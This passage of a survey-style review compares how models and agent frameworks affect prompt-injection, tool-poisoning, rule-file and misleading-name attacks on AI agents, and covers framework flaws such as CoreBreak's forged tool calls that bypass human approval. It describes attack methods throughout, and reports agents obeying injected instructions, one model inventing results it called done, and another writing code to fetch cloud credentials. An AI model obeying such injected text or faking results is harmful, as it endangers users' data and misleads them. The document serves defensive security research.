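| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | Yes, in Gemini CLI |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | Yes, in Codex |

The attacks never succeeded in Gemini CLI or Codex. Two of the models appear in both parts of the study, so a change of model doesn't explain the drop. But the two models that obeyed most often were not tested in a harness, so the results don't show that either product would protect them too.

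The number of attempts also matters, but Patel and Pai don't report it for the two products. GPT-5.5 had obeyed 9 of 39 versions without a harness. If they tried five of the 39 at random in Codex, and Codex had no effect, all five would fail about a quarter of the time. If they tried all 39 and all failed, chance would be a very poor explanation.

If the drop is real, several parts of the set-up could have caused it. Both products ran with a project instruction file and rules about which commands need the user's approval. Both also had their own search tools, so the agent could ignore the broken one and continue. Patel and Pai acknowledge that the agents might not have resisted without this alternative. They describe an email tool in the bare test but not in the harness tests, and an agent without one would have needed another way to send the list.

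Patel and Pai conclude that the vulnerability is in the model and that a framework can mitigate it. However, both agents explicitly identified the message as an attempt to steal data, so the attack seems to have failed before any approval rule had to stop it. The framework may have protected the user mainly by giving the same model a different context, in which it made a better decision.

### Why the effects range from none to large

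Much of the disagreement comes from what each study allowed to change along with the framework.

| Study | Kept the same, besides the model | Changed with the framework | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Instructions and vulnerable tools | How agents pass on work | No clear difference |
| Pan and colleagues | Tasks and memory procedure | The code that runs them | Up to 3.1 points on average |
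| Chen and colleagues | Tasks and scoring | Planning, checking and notes | 0.7 points |
| Lazer and colleagues | Goals of the attacks and abilities of the tools | Routing, memory handling and permissions | Usually none, but up to 26 points for false claims |
| Puppala and colleagues | Tasks and, where possible, tools and budgets | Tool access, retries, memory and delegation | Up to 22 points |
| Patel and Pai | Malicious error messages | Instructions, search tools and approval rules | From some successes to none |

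If researchers give two frameworks the same prompts, tools and memory, they remove most of the ways the frameworks could differ. If switching frameworks then has little effect, the remaining code matters little for that attack. Switching can have a larger effect when each framework keeps its own features, but that effect is hard to trace to one feature.

The model can also hide differences between frameworks. This may have happened with gpt-4o-mini, which did not follow the three simpler prompt injections in any framework. That is a reason to repeat a framework swap with several models, as Shaikh and Montaruli did on a much larger scale in their tool-poisoning study.

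A company choosing between Codex and a home-made agent needs to compare them as people use them, with all their instructions, tools and approval rules. A developer who wants to copy Codex's protection needs to know which of those parts to copy. To find out, researchers could repeat the error-message attack in Codex with its own search tool disabled, and again with the instruction file removed.

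## Tests that cross many models with many frameworks

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 vary both the model and the framework, though not all test every combination. Their results conflict. In the earliest study, two frameworks differed by more than any two models did. In the largest, most frameworks made almost no difference, while attack success rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 50% across models.

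### 130 attacks on a university system

In the earliest study, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025), Nguyen and Husain built a university information system in both AutoGen and CrewAI, with the same seven agents and database in each. One agent routes students' requests to specialists in subjects such as registration and finance. Nguyen and Husain ran thirteen attacks on every combination of five models and the two frameworks, for a total of 130 cases.

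| Model | Successful attacks in AutoGen | Successful attacks in CrewAI | Refusal rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 38.5% |
| Grok 2 | 5 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 38.5% |
| All five | 31 of 65 | 45 of 65 | 41.5% |

The refusal rate was 52.3% in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. The models' ranking means very little, because the best and worst differ by only two refusals in 26 cases.

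The difference between the frameworks is more convincing. Every attack that worked on a model in AutoGen also worked on that model in CrewAI, and 14 more worked only in CrewAI. If the frameworks were equally safe and the cases independent, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. The 14 cases were spread unevenly across models, with six on Grok 2 and one each on Gemini and GPT-4o.

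Nguyen and Husain used a broad definition of success. Seven of the attacks only asked for internal details such as the agents' names, instructions and tools. Another was a plain request for a student's record, which they describe as a baseline test of access controls. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent tried a forbidden action but something else blocked it.

In CrewAI, Grok 2 sometimes made up results instead of carrying out the attack. It invented a page when asked to read one on the internal network, and it returned a string that decodes to "Hello world!" when asked to search the file system for secrets. Nguyen and Husain call this "hallucinated compliance" and admit that it is hard to classify, but their results count both cases as successful attacks. In another case, Grok 2 actually wrote and ran code to fetch credentials from Google Cloud's internal service, and the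 attack failed only because the test system wasn't running on Google Cloud.

The refusals have a similar problem, because Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as rejected if the agents made no progress, and Nova Pro's agents sometimes passed a request around in circles. If these loops were more common in AutoGen, where specialists can transfer work directly to one another, part of AutoGen's advantage came from a malfunction. Ordinary requests worked in both versions, so the system wasn't generally broken.

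Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen's advantage comes from its architecture. An AutoGen agent decides whether to transfer a conversation and passes on the full history, so the next agent has another chance to notice an attack. In CrewAI, a central agent assigns the work and may summarise the request, which can remove the warning signs. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the two designs. They could have tested it by passing the full history to CrewAI's specialist agents and repeating the attacks.

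Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. By July 2026, for example, researchers were testing Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The refusal rates from late 2025 are therefore not a guide to current products.

### Twelve set-ups and eighteen models

Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning study covers 9,720 combinations, making it about 75 times as large. The overall attack success rate (ASR) of 22.9% breaks down as follows across the eleven frameworks and the bare OpenAI API.

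| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 24.2% |
| DSPy | 25.2% |
| OpenAI API, with no framework | 25.3% |
| Agno | 25.6% |
| CrewAI | 26.1% |
| smolagents | 34.4% |

Nine of the twelve, including the bare API, lie between 23.4% and 26.1%. So eight of the frameworks protected users about as well, on average, as the bare API did.

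The models differed far more.

| Model provider | ASR of each model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6%; DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
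| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that each provider's investment in safety training predicts resistance better than a model's size or age. Anthropic's results fit this, since all five of its models have below-average rates. But DeepSeek's two models differ by 40 points and OpenAI's by 26, so the provider's name alone is a poor guide to a particular model's resistance. Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic's three newest models had the lowest rates, but Mistral Large 3 had twice the rate of Mistral Large 2.

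A low rate can have several causes. Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description, which is good evidence that it recognised many of the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused explicitly in only 17 of its 453 resistant runs. A model that is bad at using tools could also appear resistant, and the study had no unpoisoned runs to rule this out. Shaikh and Montaruli also point out that the scenarios come from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data.

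Nova Pro refused more attacks than any other model in Nguyen and Husain's test but was the most susceptible in this one. The results don't necessarily conflict, because most of the earlier attacks came from the user and asked for things a model might detect as improper, while the poisoned descriptions came from a tool during a harmless task. The earlier ranking also depended on only a couple of cases. Still, choosing Nova Pro for its refusal rate in 2025 would not have protected anyone against tool poisoning.

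The wording and placement of the attack also mattered. Poisoned descriptions that gave the instruction in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance step succeeded 66.0% of the time. Instructions hidden in invisible characters never succeeded in 209 runs. Different scenarios would therefore have given a different overall success rate, even with the same models and frameworks.

### Why three frameworks stand apart

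Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that "all observed resistance is model-level". Two of their own results are hard to square with that.

AG2's low rate comes from its executor, which rarely completed outgoing calls with any of the 18 models. Of the 37 attacks that succeeded against AG2, 24 read the planted file and 13 sent a call containing the attacker's address. AG2 would have had about 199 successful attacks at the nine similar set-ups' combined rate of 24.5%, so its design probably stopped around 160.

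Pydantic AI has a lower rate because it rejects duplicate tool names. Its rate would be close to those of the other nine if the runs that this rule stopped were excluded.

The AG2 and Pydantic AI developers apparently didn't intend either mechanism as a defence against malicious text, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But the same models, given the same attacks, did less harm in AG2, and that is a framework effect even if the developers didn't intend it. It would be more accurate to conclude that the study found no *deliberate* resistance in any framework.

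smolagents raises the risk instead. Its agents write Python code to use their tools, and the model sees each tool as a Python object with documentation attached. Most other frameworks present tools as structured definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli think that models learn to distrust instructions in structured definitions and that this training carries over poorly to Python documentation. They also note that smolagents barely checks tool calls. In one type of attack, which manipulates the arguments of a tool call, 13 of 17 attempts succeeded. They don't report a test that presents the same tools to smolagents in the usual format, so which feature is responsible remains a guess.

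Name clashes also weaken the comparison. In five set-ups (LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, LlamaIndex and smolagents), Shaikh and Montaruli's own code merged the tools from the legitimate and malicious servers and kept the malicious version when two names matched. They did this because the frameworks' connecting code would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. A developer without that workaround might have got an error, as in Pydantic AI, or kept only the legitimate tool. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reuse a name, so the close agreement among the nine set-ups depends partly on the researchers' workaround.

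AG2 is a separate, community-run project that split off from Microsoft's AutoGen, so its low rate is weak evidence for Nguyen and Husain's finding that AutoGen is safer than CrewAI. The mechanisms also differ, because AG2's models still issued the malicious calls, whereas Nguyen and Husain credit AutoGen with giving its models more chances to refuse.

### What the averages hide

Shaikh and Montaruli used a chi-squared test to compare the nine similar set-ups. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed 91% of the time (χ² = 3.30, p = 0.91). When they added Pydantic AI and smolagents, that figure fell below 0.01%. The test assumes independent observations, but every set-up used the same models and scenarios, so Shaikh and Montaruli treat the result as descriptive, not as a formal test.

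Frameworks can also have equal averages even if they make some models safer and others less safe. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore calculated the gap between each model's highest and lowest rates across the nine set-ups. The median gap was 10.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 had no gap, while Llama 4 Maverick had a gap of 36.5 points.

Some of the gap between frameworks is noise. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the study, 6.5% of verdicts changed, or about three of the 45 for each pair of model and set-up. Random changes at that rate are enough to spread nine identical set-ups over roughly 8 points, so the median gap of 10.2 points is weak evidence that the framework matters for a typical model. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap is far too large to be noise, and a developer who uses that model has good reason to compare frameworks even though their averages look the same.

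### A trial scanner for tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' source code and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them, so their similar rates don't rule out the frameworks as a cause. Some have features that could limit the damage, such as Agno's option to ask the user before a tool runs, but none inspects the text that prompted the call.

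To find out what a check could do, Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that examines descriptions when a server registers its tools. It has three rules:

- It flags commands that name another tool or a web address.
- It flags encoded text.
- It flags descriptions longer than 500 characters.

They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their scenarios and on 125 harmless ones from ten public MCP servers. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 of the harmless descriptions (7.2%).

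The first rule caught every scenario that the scanner detected. The rule for encoded text caught none, because the attacks used a simple letter-substitution code and the scanner looked for other encodings. Most of the false alarms came from tool descriptions with legitimate instructions to use a neighbouring tool instead. At this false-alarm rate, a company that connects 20 harmless tools would have one or two flagged on average, few enough for a person to review.

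The share of scenarios the scanner caught may overstate the harm it would prevent. It missed some of the most effective attacks, such as instructions in another language and attacks on a tool's arguments. It also can't detect malicious instructions in a tool's output. The attackers in this test weren't trying to evade the scanner, and one who knew its rules could probably reword a description to get past them. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend combining it with checks for descriptions that change after registration and for what tools return. The maintainers they notified rejected their reports of the problem, so these remain proposals.

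### Coding agents and misleading names

Interactions between the model and the surrounding software are easier to see in coding agents. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that contains no instructions. The attacker publishes a Python file after changing only the names of variables and functions, perhaps to suggest that the program already trusts its input. When a developer later asks an agent to complete the file, the names lead it to write insecure code.

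Chang and colleagues targeted four weaknesses: running system commands built from untrusted input, allowing attackers to insert code into web pages, weak cryptography, and rebuilding program objects from untrusted data. They used two standard code scanners to check whether the finished code contained the intended weakness. A scanner's warning is weaker evidence than a working exploit, but they applied the same test to every agent.

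They ran ten models in three harnesses. The last column counts only the attempts in Codex whose code the scanners could analyse.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex | Codex, analysable code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.0% | 30.0% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 47.5% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 32.0% | 24.1% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
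| Qwen-3.5-27B | 30.8% | 25.0% | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 29.1% | 30.0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 15.0% | 16.4% | 12.1% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.7% | 24.0% | 11.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% |

Gemma-4-31B wrote the targeted weakness in 75.0% of attempts in OpenCode, 30.0% in Claude Code and 11.8% in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the opposite pattern and did worst in Codex. Under the additive model, the model accounts for about 33% of the variation in the first three columns and the harness for about 18%. The other half combines the interaction between model and harness with chance and differences in the attacks.

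Chang and colleagues built separate bait for each pair of model and harness. They kept renaming a file until the pair wrote insecure code in a trial run, so the bait for Gemma in OpenCode consists of files that had already led that pair to write insecure code. Some pairs produced no usable bait for certain weaknesses. Claude Haiku 4.5's 40.0% in OpenCode, for example, covers only weak cryptography.

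In another experiment, Chang and colleagues kept the bait and the harness fixed and changed the model. Bait for system commands tuned to Gemma-4-31B in OpenCode worked in 90% of attempts with that model and in no more than 20% with any of the other nine. Gemma's high rate is therefore partly due to the attack being tuned to it. They don't report trying the same bait in different harnesses, which would be the fairest test of whether OpenCode is riskier for Gemma than Codex is.

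Nemotron's results show how broken output can make a harness look safer than it is. Among the attempts that the scanners could analyse, 55.0% contained the weakness in Codex, compared with 29.6% in Claude Code and 12.8% in OpenCode. But the scanners could analyse only about a fifth of the Codex attempts, so the rate across all Codex attempts was 11.0%, the lowest of the three harnesses.

Code that a scanner can't parse probably won't run, so it isn't dangerous as it stands. But a developer would most likely ask the agent to try again, which makes the rate for analysable code closer to the risk of using the agent. Because that rate is based on fewer attempts and may cover easier files, it is best to publish it alongside the rate for all attempts. The choice hardly matters for Gemma-4-31B, whose rate in Codex rises only from 11.8% to 14.4% when unparseable code is excluded.

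A wider comparison of six harnesses, all running Qwen-3.5-27B, put Aider at 56.0% and the others between 22.5% and 30.8%. Aider's lead depended on the prompt language. When Chang and colleagues wrote the prompts in Traditional Chinese, Aider fell to 37.0% and OpenCode rose to 36.9%.

The names did have an effect. With Qwen-3.5-27B, the average over the six harnesses was 31.1% for the crafted names, 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. The unmodified files are listed at 0% only because Chang and colleagues selected files that had produced no such weakness in ten attempts. Some would probably have produced one in further attempts, so the neutral names may be the better baseline.

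The effect of a simple defence also varied between pairs. When Chang and colleagues added a sentence asking the agent to avoid known vulnerabilities, the rate fell for 13 of the 30 pairs, rose for 15 and stayed the same for two. In OpenCode, the rate fell from 75.0% to 30.0% for Gemma-4-31B, while it rose from 47.5% to 62.5% for the smaller Gemma-4-26B.

### Poisoned rule files and capable models

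Developers often give coding agents a rule file, which contains standing instructions for a project, and many download these files from strangers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, added a malicious instruction to such a file, telling the agent to replace a popular package of ready-made code with the attacker's version. In their tests, the replacement for NumPy was "numpy_hl", a harmless imitation that printed a message when it ran.

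Wang and colleagues developed the instruction on one agent, the OpenHands harness with the Qwen3-Coder-30B model. They then changed the model while keeping OpenHands, and separately changed the harness while keeping the model. They never changed both at once, so this was not a full crossed test.

When Wang and colleagues changed the model, susceptibility rose with capability, which they define as the share of tasks an agent completes with working code when nobody is attacking it. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the attacker's package in 23% to 50% of tasks, depending on the package, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at least 94% of tasks for each of the five packages. They think stronger models are more susceptible because they follow rule files better. That makes sense here, because the harness presents the file as guidance the model should obey. But susceptibility doesn't always rise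 with capability. In the tool-poisoning study, where the malicious text came from an outside tool, the newest Claude models were the most resistant.

When they changed the harness, they found no such relation. The correlation between capability and susceptibility was −0.186, but they tested only six harnesses. If the calculation uses one point per harness, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.87 to 0.74, so a strong relation in either direction is still possible.

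The NumPy results are also inconsistent. For OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the success rate is 24.7% in the comparison of models but 81.8% in the comparison of harnesses. The figures for the other four packages are identical in both. Without NumPy, the average success rate ranged from 33% to 98% across twelve models and from 71% to 97% across six harnesses. Much of that difference comes from the smallest model. Without it, the models ranged from 66% to 98%, a range only slightly wider than that of the harnesses.

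A further test of OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash completes a small crossed comparison. These are the average rates for the same four packages:

| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 97% | 98% |
| OpenCode | 71% | 84% |

The attack succeeded less often in OpenCode with both models, and the drop was larger with Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to OpenCode's system prompt and the way it arranges the model's input. The instruction may also have suited OpenCode less well because they had tuned it in OpenHands.

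Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the combinations in which Wang and colleagues changed both the model and the harness, with attack success rates of 31% to 59%. Because both changed, the result can't be attributed to either. Wang and colleagues also examined all 87 of this combination's NumPy tasks. The attack succeeded in 27, including three in which the model recognised the injection and still complied. In another 33, the agent imported the fake package, found that it wasn't installed and went back to the real one. The agent refused out of suspicion in 16 and silently ignored the instruction in 11.

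The agent started to obey the attacker in 60 of the 87 tasks (69%), although the reported success rate is 31%. Of those 60 attacks, 33 failed because the attacker's package was not installed. Many of the 33 might have succeeded if the package had already been on the computer or the harness had installed missing packages automatically.

### The same attacks in Claude Code and Codex

The clearest evidence that model and framework interact comes from running the same attacks on every combination. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) ran three models in both Claude Code and Codex and replayed published attacks from three collections. AgentHazard spreads harmful requests over several messages. AgentDyn hides instructions in content that the agent reads during tasks such as shopping. DTap uses both methods against systems such as customer records and medical software. Each cell gives the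 attack success rate in Claude Code, then in Codex.

| Attacks | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 68.9% / 56.7% | 62.2% / 36.7% | 64.4% / 71.1% |
| AgentDyn | 7.1% / 1.8% | 1.8% / 3.6% | 23.2% / 10.7% |
| DTap | 53.1% / 16.3% | 36.7% / 58.2% | 56.1% / 36.7% |

On DTap, moving from Claude Code to Codex made MiniMax much safer and Kimi much less safe. With 98 tasks in each cell, chance is unlikely to explain either change. A filter that treats every model alike can't explain these opposite changes, or the reversals in *AgentCanary*. Which harness is safer also depends on the attack. Kimi was safer in Claude Code on DTap but safer in Codex on AgentHazard, so advice about which harness to run it in would need to specify the threat.

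Mao and colleagues mainly aimed to automate the search for weaknesses. Their system proposes a reason why an attack might succeed, tests it, and keeps the explanations, called "concepts", that repeatedly lead to successful attacks. One concept is that an agent may accept a claim of ownership in place of real authorisation. To reuse a concept, the system writes a new attack based on it and has one attempt at each task.

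Concepts found in Claude Code had an average ASR of 37.7% in Codex, 6.2 points lower than concepts found in Codex itself. Concepts found in Codex averaged 40.8% in Claude Code, 9.2 points lower than Claude Code's own. When Mao and colleagues moved AgentHazard concepts between models within Claude Code, the concepts achieved, on average, 88% of the ASR of those found on the target model. Attackers can apparently reuse most of what they learn on one agent against another.

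The published attacks provide a baseline that required no search. Averaged over the three collections, they succeeded 41.5% of the time in Claude Code and 32.4% in Codex. Concepts transferred from Codex to Claude Code did no better than this baseline, while those transferred from Claude Code to Codex beat it by about 5 percentage points. The model that searched for attacks also differed between the harnesses, with Claude Opus 4.8 used in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, so some of the losses in transfer could reflect the attacking model's skill.

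Mao and colleagues sorted their 117 concepts into eight families, such as false claims of authorisation and harm split across innocent-looking steps. Changing only the harness altered the set of families found about as much as changing only the model. The number of families found in both settings, divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.51 for harness changes and 0.50 for model changes.

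They then added checks aimed at the families' causes. For example, one check verifies authorisation before a privileged action, and another evaluates the combined effect of several steps. Averaged over the three models, the checks reduced the ASR on AgentHazard from 77.4% to 36.7% in Claude Code and from 74.8% to 33.3% in Codex, a drop of about 41 points in each. Both harnesses evidently lacked protection that their developers could add without changing the model, although about a third of the attacks still succeeded with the checks in place.

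## Flaws in framework code that do not depend on the model's choice

Researchers can measure how often an attack works by swapping models or frameworks, but they have to infer why. If they can read the agent's code, they can find the cause more directly by tracing the attacker's data from where it enters the agent to where it does harm, and checking whether a model has to do anything along the way. If it doesn't, changing the model can't fix the flaw.

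Suppose the attacker in the contract example instead sends the company's agent a message containing a ready-made tool call that opens the password file. If the orchestration code runs that call without any input from the model, the attack will work every time, whichever model the company uses. Someone who saw only the success rates might conclude that all the models share a weakness, even though none of them processed the message.

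### Vulnerabilities with and without a model in the loop

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) sorts software flaws by whether exploiting them requires an LLM to act. In an "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability, the LLM must write code or a query that the software runs, choose a tool or its arguments, or produce output that later code displays or parses unsafely. An "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerability also affects software built around LLMs, but an attacker can exploit it without any action by a model.

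Langroid, a framework for building agents, had a flaw that let attackers run commands on the host computer. An attacker could get an agent to put a malicious expression into a query plan, and Langroid would then evaluate the expression as code. A model that refused to write the expression would have stopped the attack. But switching to that model would have left the unsafe evaluation in place, and a better-worded request might have got past the new model too.

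LiteLLM, which gives developers a single interface to many companies' models, had a flaw that let an attacker make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice by setting a parameter in an ordinary request. Developers use LiteLLM partly so that they can switch models easily, but switching models would not have prevented this attack.

Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Five researchers read the descriptions, exploits and patches, and identified 41 LLM-in-the-loop and 75 LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or expressions that the model had generated. Seven involved generated database queries, seven involved tool calls, and the other seven involved the display or parsing of the model's output.

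The share of cases in which a model was necessary, 41 of 116, depends heavily on which flaws count as belonging to LLM software. Ma and colleagues excluded the other 2,772 vulnerabilities as unrelated to LLMs, and most of those presumably need no model. If none of them does, including them lowers the share to 1.4%.

Ma and colleagues also tested the patches. For each of the 116 vulnerabilities, they wrote security tests that succeeded against the old version and failed against the repaired one. Where an exploit needed output from a model, they replayed prepared malicious output instead of asking a live model for it. This treats the harmful call as certain, so only the code can prevent the harm. A patch that blocks the exploit should protect users against the tested outputs even if their model produces them every time. The tests don't measure how often a real model would do so.

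LlamaIndex ran database queries written by a model, and a malicious query could create files on the computer. The developers fixed this flaw by making the database block the dangerous operation, however the model phrases the query. When Ma and colleagues gave the same flaw to an AI repair tool, its attempted fix filtered out suspicious words instead, which also blocked harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach".

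### CoreBreak

In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws similar to the ready-made tool call in the example above. They call the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reported from the Black Hat security conference that components from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel accepted data shaped like a tool call without checking that a model had produced it. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so its safety training and system prompt could not block them.

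The attacks had different requirements, and each company fixed a different check.

| Component | What the attacker needed | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents | A login that allowed requests to the agent | Rejects tool calls supplied by the caller |
| Google: human approval in the Agent Development Kit (ADK) | A way to add or change events in the agent's session history | Compares the approval with the tool and arguments in the recorded call |
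| Google: resumable sessions in ADK | A way to submit a message containing a function call | Rejects function calls in users' messages |
| Vercel: packages for running Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | Requires a one-time authorisation that matches a call the model made |

The access an attacker needs matters as much as the missing checks. A remote user with a login could attack the AWS service directly. Vercel's flaws helped only attackers whose code was already inside the sandbox, perhaps through a malicious software package, and who wanted to reach tools outside it. These flaws scored 6.3 out of 10 for severity, compared with 8.6 for the AWS flaw and 9.3 for Google's approval flaw. In every case, the attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed, so there was little to steal if the agent had no sensitive tools.

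The missing proof also differed between frameworks. Google's approval feature holds a sensitive tool call until a person confirms it, and the attacker could forge the confirmation. Checking that a model had produced the call would not by itself have shown that a person had approved it. CoreBreak is therefore a shared design mistake, in which software treats the form of a message as proof of where it came from. The frameworks don't share the faulty code, so installing Google's update would not protect a Vercel user.

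Of the four possible findings, CoreBreak fits the one in which several companies make similar mistakes separately. But the flaw can still be framework-level within each company's framework. Updating ADK, for example, repairs the approval check for every agent that uses it. In Vercel's case, someone could easily blame the wrong company, because the flaws were in Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode, not in Codex or OpenCode themselves.

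Vercel's repair resembles the one-shot tickets that Zhi and colleagues tested against replayed results.

AWS's response is harder to classify. It fixed the managed service by July 31, but a similar path remained in Strands, the open-source framework that Ingber and Ivgi say AgentCore's harness is built on. The Hacker News found the path still in the code on August 5. A proposed change to remove it had been closed in June without adoption. Ingber and Ivgi said AWS told them this behaviour was the customer's responsibility. AWS added a page to the Strands documentation telling developers to build the message history themselves and not from input a caller can shape.

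This is only partly a framework-level flaw because, although a change to Strands would remove the path, only some agents built on Strands share the weakness. An application is exposed through this path if it lets untrusted callers submit structured messages, but not if it accepts plain text from its users and keeps its own history. AWS has a point that developers control this, but a warning doesn't help developers who haven't read it.

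### Check Point's findings in six frameworks

At the same conference, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google ADK. *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a blog post about the briefing, summarizes its main message as "prompt injection is not the bug" and places the fault in the frameworks. The evidence that the frameworks are at fault is stronger for some of the flaws than for others.

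*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), Check Point's own technical account, traces the three LangGraph flaws through the component that saves an agent's state so that it can resume work later. Two were injection flaws, in which text from a user became part of a database query. The third was unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation turns saved data back into program objects, and it is unsafe if the data can determine which code runs in the process.

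Porat combined one of the injection flaws with the deserialisation flaw to run commands on the server. The attacker needs only to send an ordinary web request that reaches the vulnerable search function. No model has to read a prompt or issue a tool call, so the exploit would work whichever model the developer used.

Tal describes some of the other flaws in Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. In LangChain, the attacker asks the agent to call a tool with particular parameters. The request looks harmless, but when LangChain saves and reloads the record of the call, it creates an object of the attacker's choosing. CrewAI's flaw was in an old PDF parser. The developers wanted only the text of a document, but the parser also processed images, fonts and other content, so just reading a malicious PDF could trigger the flaw.

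*The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), an essay based largely on press coverage of the briefing, describes the Microsoft and Google cases. In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user's injected text could enter the saved state and run as code when another user rewound the session. In Google ADK, a component meant for development could write generated Python code to a file, which ran when the program imported it.

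| Framework | Type of flaw | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Database injection and unsafe deserialisation | Nothing |
| CrewAI | Vulnerable PDF parser | At most, open a document as part of its task |
| LangChain | Unsafe deserialisation | Issue a harmless-looking call containing the attacker's data |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Unsafe deserialisation | Apparently, pass injected text into the saved state |
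| Google ADK | Generated code written to a file and run | Unclear |

None of these accounts describes the AutoGen findings in enough detail to include them. Their totals also differ slightly. Tal counts 21 findings and 12 CVEs (public identifiers for software flaws), but for a wider project that also covered Cloudflare. The blog post's title calls all eleven flaws CVEs, whereas *The Runtime Is the Bug* reports that the Google and Microsoft cases had no CVEs as of August 6.

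Unsafe deserialisation appears in three of the five frameworks in the table, possibly because agents constantly save and restore conversations, tool calls and unfinished work. Check Point also found path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, and server-side request forgery, the type of flaw described above in LiteLLM. Tal says most of the flaws were simple to fix because the developers had left out a check or made a wrong calculation.

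Exploiting the LangChain flaw requires a model, but the model doesn't have to make a bad decision. The model has to pass on the attacker's data, which makes the flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability by Ma and colleagues' definition. But it only has to carry out what seems to be a normal request, so a more cautious model would have little reason to refuse. Tal points out that a filter for prompt injection wouldn't necessarily block the request either. In the Langroid case, by contrast, the model had to write a malicious expression, which a cautious model might recognise.

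I expect changing the model to make no difference to the LangGraph exploit, little difference to the LangChain one and possibly a large difference to the Langroid one. Only the first prediction follows from the code. The other two would need testing, because Tal gives no success rates for different models.

The LangChain and Microsoft attacks still use prompt injection to get the attacker's text in. Blocking the injection would prevent those attacks, at least until someone found a new wording. Fixing the deserialisation removes the danger even when the injection works, which is a good reason to fix it first.

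### Old weaknesses in new software

Security researchers had been finding such flaws in agent software for some time. The 19 remote-code-execution flaws in 11 frameworks that Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite come from LLMSmith, a 2024 study by Liu, Deng and colleagues. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it as an example of familiar bugs reappearing when the software that connects a model to its tools validates input poorly. Check Point found eleven flaws two years later, which suggests that developers hadn't learned from the earlier findings. However, the two projects used different methods, so comparing their totals wouldn't show whether frameworks got better or worse.

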